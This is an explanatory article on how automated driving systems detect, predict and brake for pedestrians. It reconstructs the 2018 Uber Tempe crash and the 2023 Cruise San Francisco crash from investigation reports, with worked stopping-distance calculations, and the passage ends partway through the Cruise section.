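# How self-driving cars misjudge pedestrians: analysing the failures and testing for them

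## How a self-driving car sees, predicts and brakes

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS) made up of sensors, computers and software does all the driving. Some of these cars already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

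To avoid hitting a pedestrian, the automated driving system (ADS) must detect the person, estimate where they will go next and brake in time. A collision can start with an error at any of those steps. Engineers who investigate a collision work backwards to find the error, while those who test a system try to provoke errors before they cause a collision, using recorded data, a closed track or simulation. Both groups face the same difficulty. Pedestrians mostly behave in ordinary ways, so a system can do very well on a test of ordinary behaviour and still fail when someone falls over or turns back halfway across the road.

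### One pedestrian, step by step

Engineers call the software between the sensors and the brakes the stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic version, in which separate modules each pass their output to the next. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb ahead of a car doing 25 mph. This car, the one under analysis, is called the ego vehicle.

A Waymo car first senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture colour and text, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera image. (Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.) At this stage the car records the woman only as a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser points.

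Perception turns those into objects. Detection marks out the region she occupies, usually as a box with a position and a size, and classification gives the box a label such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Tracking then links the boxes from successive moments into a track, which gives her speed and heading. The label can affect later calculations of who might reach the car's path. For these calculations, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, assume that a pedestrian can set off in any direction but a bicycle can veer at most 22.5 degrees to either side. If the woman is mislabelled as a cyclist, the calculation leaves out part of the road where she could go.

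The predictor uses the track to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Because she could do more than one thing, it often outputs several possible futures, or modes, each with a probability, such as 70% for "waits" and 30% for "steps out". The planner combines these with the map and the route to choose a path and speed for the ego vehicle, and a control layer turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

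*Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining perception to prediction, notes that modules often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. If the woman glanced over her shoulder, the camera recorded it, but the predictor doesn't receive that information unless the designers included it in the track. Errors, however, do pass between modules. A box half a metre out of place can lead to a wrong speed in the track, then a wrong prediction, then a late brake command.

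### Modular stacks and end-to-end networks

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final driving, whereas a modular team would tune the detector and predictor separately, each for its own task. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, the first true commercial example, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds the developers Wayve and Waabi. The design is attractive because no fixed interface discards information, so the glance over the shoulder can affect the braking if the network has learned to use it.

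A modular stack can log whether it drew a box around the woman, how it labelled her and which movements it predicted for her. A pure end-to-end network need not produce any of those records, which can make a collision harder to explain.

In practice the two designs overlap. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems described that way keep their internal structure and differ from modular ones mainly in that all their parts are trained around the final plan. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that classical modular stacks still dominate on the road, but such hybrids are emerging in industry. Waymo's design, which the company describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), is one of them. One component fuses the sensor data and outputs explicit objects along with embeddings,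 learned lists of numbers that can carry detail no label captures. Another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks those trajectories.

Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar, though Axios points out that the company has a commercial stake in that judgement. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more favourable, crediting large end-to-end models with responding appropriately to unusual pedestrians without being programmed to do so. The dispute matters less for tracing errors, because a car with either architecture still has to detect a pedestrian, predict her movements and brake, and a failure at any of these steps can make the brake command come too late.

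### Intent, crossing and trajectory

"Predicting a pedestrian" can mean predicting her intent, her action or her trajectory. Her intent is what she means to do, such as cross the road. Her action is what she does, such as crossing, which a camera can record. Her trajectory is the series of positions she will occupy over time. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) found that "intent prediction" and "action prediction" were about equally common in research papers, and that nearly all the papers meant predicting the action, whichever phrase they used.

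PIE, a widely used set of street videos filmed from a moving car, has separate labels for whether a pedestrian intends to cross and whether they do. Since nobody can observe intent, its makers showed the clips to human viewers, asked whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and averaged the answers. In the samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba drew from PIE, 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) were labelled as intending to cross, but only 499 of 1,781 (28%) crossed in front of the car. The viewers may still have judged intent correctly, because a person who wants to cross may wait for the car to pass or cross somewhere else.

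A pedestrian may also step into the road without intending to cross it. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of someone at a bus stop who steps out to look for the bus.

The planner ultimately needs the woman's trajectory, because a collision depends on whether she is in the lane when the car gets there. Estimating her intent is still useful because, as Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, intent exists before the first step into the road, so a correct estimate gives the car more time to respond. A wrong estimate can cause a dangerous manoeuvre or an unnecessary stop.

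### How long an error can last

How much time the car has depends on its stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between a correct estimate of the danger and the moment the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins. The second is the distance it covers while braking, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) lists as the minimum stopping distance.

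At 25 mph, a self-driving car moves at 11.2 m/s. If it starts braking after a delay of 0.5 s and decelerates at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels 5.6 m before braking and 8.9 m while braking, for a total of 14.5 m. Human drivers usually take longer to respond. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses 1.5 s as a typical delay, which raises the total to 25.7 m.

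Now the woman steps into the car's lane when it is 30 m away, and stops there. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users meet if both carry on as a motion model predicts, most simply at constant speed and heading. Here it is 30 ÷ 11.2, or 2.7 s. The car has less time than that to act. The latest braking time is the last moment at which braking can still prevent the impact, and it comes when the gap has shrunk to the stopping distance. Westhofen and colleagues define the same limit under the name "time to brake". If D is the gap at the start, the time left is

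(D − d)/v = (30 − 14.5)/11.2 ≈ 1.4 s

Suppose the driving system fails to detect a pedestrian as she steps out, or predicts that she will go back to the kerb. The car carries on at 25 mph until the system corrects the error.

| The error lasts | Gap when it ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30.0 m | Car stops 15.5 m short |
| 1.0 s | 18.8 m | Car stops 4.3 m short |
| 1.4 s | 14.5 m | Car stops just in front of her |
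| 1.8 s | 9.9 m | Impact at about 18 mph |
| 2.2 s | 5.4 m | Impact at 25 mph, before the brakes bite |

An error therefore causes a collision only if it lasts past the latest braking time. A car that brakes at that time just stops before reaching her, but one that brakes only 0.8 s later hits her at full speed. A driver with the 1.5 s delay would have had only 0.4 s to spare at the start.

An error that outlasts the limit does not always cause a collision. Had the woman kept walking at 1.4 m/s, she would have covered 3.8 m in those 2.7 s, more than the width of many traffic lanes. A detection that flickers on and off can have the same effect as one long error if each appearance is too short to start a usable track. An error can also shorten the limit by making the car speed up or turn towards someone, which brings the latest braking time forward.

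A car can hit a pedestrian even when its perception and prediction make no errors. If the woman steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph needs 14.5 m to stop and hits her at about 13 mph, however good its detector is. At 20 mph it would need only 10.2 m and would stop in time. The question is then why the planner chose 25 mph beside a van that could hide someone.

TTC is easy to calculate but poor at detecting danger to pedestrians. While the woman stands at the kerb, a constant-velocity model predicts that she will stay there, so her TTC is infinite until she moves. Westhofen and colleagues describe a related problem at intersections, where two predicted paths may cross but seldom put both road users at the crossing point at the same instant, so TTC is usually infinite there too. When Gamerdinger and colleagues tested TTC on simulated crash scenes, it flagged only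 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, though nearly all of its flags were correct. It missed so many partly because the labels were generous, allowing for a pedestrian to change direction at any moment. Gamerdinger and colleagues' own measure, which also allows for sudden turns, flagged 45%.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A car may brake too late because a component malfunctions, for example when a camera fails or a computer crashes. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers such malfunctions. Often, though, every part works as designed and the design is inadequate for the situation. This is called a functional insufficiency, and a second standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

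*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds of weakness that the second standard recognises. The specification may have a gap, for example if it omits that people cross where there is no crosswalk. Or the technology may not perform well enough for the task; *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Either weakness can go unnoticed until particular circumstances, called the triggering condition, expose it. For example, a detector whose training data includes few people lying down can work well until it has to detect someone who has fallen.

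The two standards sometimes overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware damage to the first and the effects of weather to the second, but places a cracked lens that lets in moisture under both. Sensors that drift out of alignment with age can fall under either.

Faults and functional insufficiencies need different remedies. A second, identical computer protects against the first one breaking, but not against a functional insufficiency, because both computers make the same mistake, as Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Safety Shell*. They cite an analysis of disengagements, occasions when automated driving stopped during supervised tests, that attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. Those figures are old and cover every kind of traffic situation, so they are a poor guide to the shares among pedestrian collisions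 today. But they do suggest that an investigator who finds no broken part should still look for a functional insufficiency.

### Rare things that pedestrians do

When a self-driving car misjudges a pedestrian, the triggering condition is often something the pedestrian does. Six behaviours matter most. They are rare among the pedestrians a car passes, but not necessarily among those killed by cars.

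- Darting out. NHTSA's *2022 FARS/CRSS Pedestrian/Bicyclist Manual*, the coding guide of the US road-safety regulator, keeps "dart-out" for someone who walks or runs into the road from behind an obstruction that hid them until an instant before impact. Running out in plain view is a "dash". A dart-out leaves perception almost no time, whereas in a dash the car may have tracked the person for several seconds and predicted the wrong thing.
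- Crossing mid-block, away from an intersection. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet, 73% of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened at places that were not intersections, though not all of those people were crossing. In the same year 76% of the deaths happened in the dark.
- Stopping or turning back part-way. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, collect field evidence that people abandon a crossing and retreat to the kerb, and that when danger appears mid-road some run forward while others step back.
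- Pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was doing when an Uber test car killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Her outline combined features of two classes of road user.
- Falling. NHTSA has a category for people who stumble, fall or roll into a vehicle's path, whether because of the road surface, a medical problem, alcohol or some other mishap.
- Directing traffic. A police officer stands in the lane on purpose, and the hand signals are instructions to the car. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to help interpret such scenes, and says that models of this kind are too slow to control the car in real time.

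## Reconstructing the 2018 Tempe collision second by second

Late on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when a self-driving Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) and put an employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the main record of what the ADS computed in the last seconds before the impact.

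The investigators built their timeline from the recorded data and sensor playback that Uber gave them. Volvo's own control modules had separately recorded how the car moved, and their record agreed with Uber's. The classifications and predicted paths in the timeline rest on Uber's data alone, because Volvo's pedestrian-detection system was off and recorded nothing.

According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigation's first findings, the sensors registered Herzberg about 6 s before impact, and the ADS determined 1.3 s before impact that it needed to brake hard. The final report revised these times to 5.6 s and 1.2 s. The corrections matter because a car at 45 mph covers 2 m in a tenth of a second.

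| Time to impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Estimates her speed |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | No response |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | No response to her; plans to slow for a right turn |
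| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static | No response |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; suppresses braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
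| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Disengages when the operator turns the wheel |

The car lost about 5 mph in the last second and a half because it was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection. Read alone, the speed column could make this look like a late reaction to Herzberg. The ADS did plan a slowdown because of her 0.2 seconds before impact, but it is unclear from the data whether that slowdown began before the operator took over.

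### Why the predicted path kept resetting

Uber's ADS predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of positions where the sensors had already detected it. The software chose the goal based on the object's label, and normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

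A new object has only one known position, which gives no speed or direction, so the prediction usually went back to "static" after a change of label. If the label lasted until the next observations, the ADS had a little history again and combined it with the goal. At 3.9 s it therefore predicted a vehicle driving along the left lane, and at 2.5 s a bicycle riding along it, although Herzberg was walking across that lane the whole time. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what in the crash, identifies the loss of path information at each reclassification as the reason the ADS could not predict her path and warn of a collision.

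The lost history was probably only part of the problem. At 3.9 s and 2.5 s before impact, the ADS had some history but still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the lane, because it based her goal on the wrong label.

The label "other" caused a different error. The ADS used it for unknown objects and assigned them no goal, because it could not predict where they were heading. It treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. This works for a traffic cone, but if a pedestrian is walking towards the car's lane, the ADS detects no conflict until she is already there. At 1.5 s Herzberg was partly in the lane, and the planner generated a path to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

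By 1.2 s before impact, the ADS had again classified her as a bicycle. It now placed her fully in the car's path, but apparently expected her to travel along the lane, the goal it assigned to bicycles, rather than cross it.

The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Every step in the table resulted from the system's design, so the problem was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault.

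A developer could look for this kind of instability in recorded drives. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a rule that software can check. A newly detected object must get a class within 1 s and keep it until the object disappears. The ADS had broken that rule by 3.8 s before impact at the latest. Nobody has to label the recording by hand, so the check is practical to run over thousands of hours of driving. But it would miss a label that was wrong and stable. If the ADS had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, it would have passed the check and still predicted the wrong path.

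Software other than Uber's can have the same problem. In a simulation in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the driving software Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.

### When braking had to start

Uber limited how hard the ADS could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. The second limit is a limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. With both in force, the stopping distance has to include the build-up. Take a starting speed of 20 m/s, or just under 45 mph:

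- Deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s to reach its maximum. In that time the car travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.7 m and slows to 15.1 m/s.
- From 15.1 m/s at a steady 7 m/s², it needs another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 m.

The total stopping distance is 42 m, which a car at 20 m/s covers in 2.1 s. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the ADS had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact. Its latest prediction at that point, made 2.5 s before impact, was that she was cycling along the next lane. It did not correct this until 1.5 s before impact.

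This calculation assumes a level, dry road, a constant speed before braking, and no delay between the decision to brake and the brakes engaging. Any delay would make the deadline earlier. The calculation also assumes that the car had to stop, although slowing down might have given Herzberg time to walk clear. The true deadline could therefore be slightly earlier or later than 2.1 s, but the ADS was not predicting a collision just before or just after that point.

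The jerk limit had a large effect on the deadline:

| Braking from 20 m/s | Stopping distance | Latest braking time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | 32 m | 1.6 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 1.4 s |
| 9.0 m/s² at once (the 0.92 g the car could reach) | 22 m | 1.1 s |

The Tempe police calculated the 0.92 g figure from the car's capabilities and the friction of the road. The reference braking model in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lets deceleration build at 12.65 m/s³, two and a half times Uber's jerk limit.

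### The second of suppressed braking

At 1.2 s before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a steady deceleration of 19.3²/(2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s². This was more than the ADS would apply but less than the 9.0 m/s² the car could reach.

When a situation needed braking beyond the software's limits, the software classed it as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for 1 s, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the ADS alerted the operator as the pause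 began, but according to the final report no alert sounded until the pause ended, 0.2 s before impact.

After the pause, the ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. By then the car had covered about 19 of the 22 m it had left before impact, and no braking could have made much difference.

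When the suppression began, 1.2 s before impact, the car could physically have stopped in time, but only with almost instant full braking and with less than 2 m to spare. If the ADS had braked then within its own limits, the braking would have built up slowly and the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. With the car's full braking and the later jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the impact would have been at about 15 mph, which she would have been far more likely to survive. The suppression, the jerk limit and the rule against braking only to soften an impact all removed chances to reduce the harm, but to avoid the collision with any margin, the ADS had to predict her path earlier.

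### Could the ADS recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

Many accounts give a simpler explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers", and IEEE Spectrum reported that it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. This explanation still appeared in 2026, when *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* quoted a summary that described the alleged flaw as "not recognising the jaywalking pedestrian".

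Both the final report and the NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, released with the evidence, say that the ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Both also describe how the software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would make no sense if, as this wording suggests, it could not recognise them. The software gave these pedestrians no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, but it could still predict a mid-block crossing from their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

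The analysis in the NTSB's final report supports the second version. The NTSB states that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and so depended on consistent tracking and classification. The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not explain why, except to remark that identifying objects is hard for any ADS. The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause, but the investigators did not establish that it was responsible.

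A test using a dummy without a bicycle might have missed the weakness that led to Herzberg's death. If Uber had sent such a dummy across the road mid-block, the ADS might have labelled it a pedestrian throughout, predicted that it would continue across the lane, and braked. Uber could then have recorded a pass for mid-block crossings. Experience on the road had not removed the weakness either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they did encounter people crossing away from crosswalks.

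### What Volvo and Uber simulated

An investigator can test an explanation for a crash by changing one part of the system and asking whether the crash would still have happened. Two companies ran such counterfactual simulations for the Tempe collision.

Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's approach, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the simulations, the system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and applied the brakes 1.4 s before impact, even if the driver did nothing.

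These results depend on Volvo's assumptions that its sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful versions, the car slowed just enough for her to walk out of its way, so she might not have been safe if she had stopped when she noticed it. Video of the actual crash shows her looking towards the car about 1 s before impact. Volvo's system was also at the edge of its specification, which covered pedestrians at car speeds of up to 43 mph. Nobody weighted the 20 versions by how likely they were, so the 17 successes don't amount to an 85% chance of survival.

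Independent tests make Volvo's result more credible. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US group, also said the Volvo system would have prevented or mitigated the crash.

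Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact, when she was 88 m away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began braking more than 4 s before impact. A steady deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², well within the old braking limits, would then have stopped the car in time. By Uber's figures, better classification and prediction would have prevented the collision without any change to emergency braking.

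By September 2018 Uber had changed several parts of the software:

- The ADS kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it couldn't avoid.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

The simulation tested these changes together with others, so it can't show how much the retained history contributed. It does show that the sensors had recorded enough information for software to recognise her in time. Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they finished the new version, so the simulation can't show how that version would have handled a different pedestrian. The recorded data also came from a car that did not brake, so the outcome after the first brake command depends on a model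 of what would have happened next.

Volvo had a product to defend and Uber had a test programme to restart, and each chose the version of events and the assumptions for its own simulations. The simulations aren't necessarily wrong, and they can show that a remedy was feasible. But measuring how reliable the remedy is, and how often it makes the car brake unnecessarily, requires tests on many other cases. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but it had resumed testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority.

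### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up with about 1 s left. She turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The safety driver told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Newsday (2023). Herzberg becomes visible in the dashcam video only about 2 s before impact, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. When police returned four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 m away.

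An attentive operator would have had time to stop. The car came out of a bend 3.9 s and 74 m before the point of impact. NTSB calculated that it would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 s of that moment. That limit looks too strict, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 s that a full stop takes from the 3.9 s available. The car would cover only about 21 m while stopping, so the operator could have waited roughly 2.7 s, less the time the brakes need to reach full force.

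The investigators also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

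A human-factors consultant writing for Visual Expert called it "highly surprising" that the investigators named the operator as the probable cause, given what they had accepted about the other factors. The objection has some merit, because the same report concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had designed the ADS to rely on a person doing that. Criminal responsibility also fell on the operator. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al.), while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

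The changing labels, the lost history and the suppressed braking are technical errors described in the timeline and the separate findings, but not in the probable cause. One finding is that Uber did not adequately manage the risk of an ADS that could not correctly classify a pedestrian crossing mid-block or predict her path.

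## Deciding which part failed in San Francisco (2023) and Santa Monica (2026)

Uber's replay of the Tempe data changed several parts of the software at once. To test whether one part caused a collision, an investigator corrects only that part's output and works out whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian. If it would not have, that part's error was a cause, though there may be others.

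A "correct" output has to mean the best one that the sensor data supported at the time. Under a looser definition, prediction would be at fault in almost every collision, because a predictor that knew the future could have prevented it. The investigator must also choose which outcome to explain. In San Francisco, some errors led to the impact and others led the car to drag the pedestrian afterwards.

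### San Francisco: a pedestrian in plain view

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco, against the pedestrian signal, when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. She ended up in the next lane, where a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

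Cruise commissioned two reports. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a timeline, measured from the moment Cruise's car hit the pedestrian.

| Time to impact | Car's speed | Pedestrian | Cruise's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 5.5 mph | Enters the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection | Predicts that she will cross its lane; keeps accelerating |
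| 5.3 s | 13.5 mph | Leaves the car's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 s | – | Is about to stop in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision; no response |
| 2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed |
| 2.0 s | – | Still with the Nissan | Loses her track; detects her only intermittently from here |
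| 1.17 s | 17.9 mph | Separates from the Nissan | Accelerates gently |
| 0.78 s | 18.4 mph | Enters the car's lane 21.5 ft (6.6 m) ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| 0.41 s | – | In the car's lane | Collision checker predicts an impact |
| 0.25 s | 19.1 mph | In the car's lane | Sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The car hits her | Has lost 0.5 mph |

Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise released Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions. Exponent's findings against Cruise, its client, therefore deserve more trust than those in Cruise's favour. One finding against Cruise is that the car would have avoided contact altogether if it had braked when the pedestrian entered the lane, 0.78 s before impact.

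### When the car could still have stopped

When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the self-driving car was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her, based on its recorded speeds. The next table uses the same braking assumptions as the earlier examples, a 0.5 s delay before the brakes take effect and then a steady deceleration of 7 m/s².

| Cruise's car responds when | Distance to the point of impact | Outcome |
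|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 23 m | Stops 15 m short |
| She separates from the Nissan | 9.7 m | Stops 1 m short |
| She enters the car's lane | 6.6 m | Impact at about 13 mph |

The last row looks worse than Exponent's finding because of the assumed delay. From 18.4 mph the car needs 4.8 m to stop, which leaves 1.7 m, or 0.2 s, for the software to respond and the brakes to engage. A computer might manage that, but this one took 0.53 s just to send the command. A former self-driving executive told Luu, who published detailed notes on the two reports, that a lag that long was unsurprising.

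So a car that waited for her to enter its lane had almost no time to react, while one that responded to the Nissan's collision had nearly 2 s. We can use these figures to work out what a correct output from each part of the stack would have achieved.

The perception system had tracked the pedestrian for 36 s before it lost her. By the end the car was braking for an unidentified object in the road, which the software treated as a possible pedestrian. Steady tracking would have helped, but perhaps not by much. She and the Nissan were together in the next lane until 1.17 s before impact, so extrapolating her motion would probably not have put her in the car's path. Even if the car had responded as soon as they separated, it would have stopped only about a metre short of her.

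There was more time for prediction. At 4.8 s before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but according to Exponent the ADS did not account for a possible collision between them. A correct prediction would have been that the Nissan might hit her and that she could end up almost anywhere nearby. Koopman adds that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the path of Cruise's car.

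A warning would have made no difference unless the planner also slowed down for a danger outside the car's lane. If neither the planner nor the part that should give the warning was designed to handle such a danger, correcting only one might not change the collision. An investigator who changes one part at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither was at fault, so investigators have to test the two together as well as separately.

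Luu quotes internal messages in which Cruise's staff called the idea of braking for another driver's collision an "insane hypothetical". Their objection was reasonable before the Nissan hit her, because drivers nearly always brake for a person standing in front of them, and a car that slowed whenever two predicted paths crossed would slow very often. But by 2.9 s before the Cruise car hit her, the first collision had happened and the car's camera had captured it, so the ADS had to recognise the collision rather than predict it.

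A human driver could have stopped in time. Even with a 1.5 s delay, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have stopped about 7 m short. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The former executive thought most would have stopped, while Luu guessed most would have slowed down.

The planner's earlier choice of speed also passes the counterfactual test. The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 s the woman was in its lane, and kept accelerating after she left. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph from then on, it would have been about 13 m from the point of impact when she re-entered the lane, and would have needed less than 6 m to stop.

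Here, though, the test counts too many things as failures. If the car had left the traffic lights one second later, it would also have been far enough back to stop, but nobody would call its departure time an error. To count as a failure, an output should also fall short of a standard that existed before the crash. Koopman points to California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. The car correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane in time, but Koopman objects that the planner relied on that prediction to accelerate towards her, which left less time to react if something unexpected happened.

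Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As in Tempe, the errors before the impact look like functional insufficiencies.

### The drag and the misread impact

The collision detector placed the woman at the side of the car when she was in front of it. She was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, and the detector was working from an inaccurate track. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it classified this one as a side impact, so it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and tried to pull over.

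Cruise attributed part of the problem to a map error, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car reached 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's legs, and the software registered the slip as a fault and stopped the car. Remote operators connected while the car was already moving.

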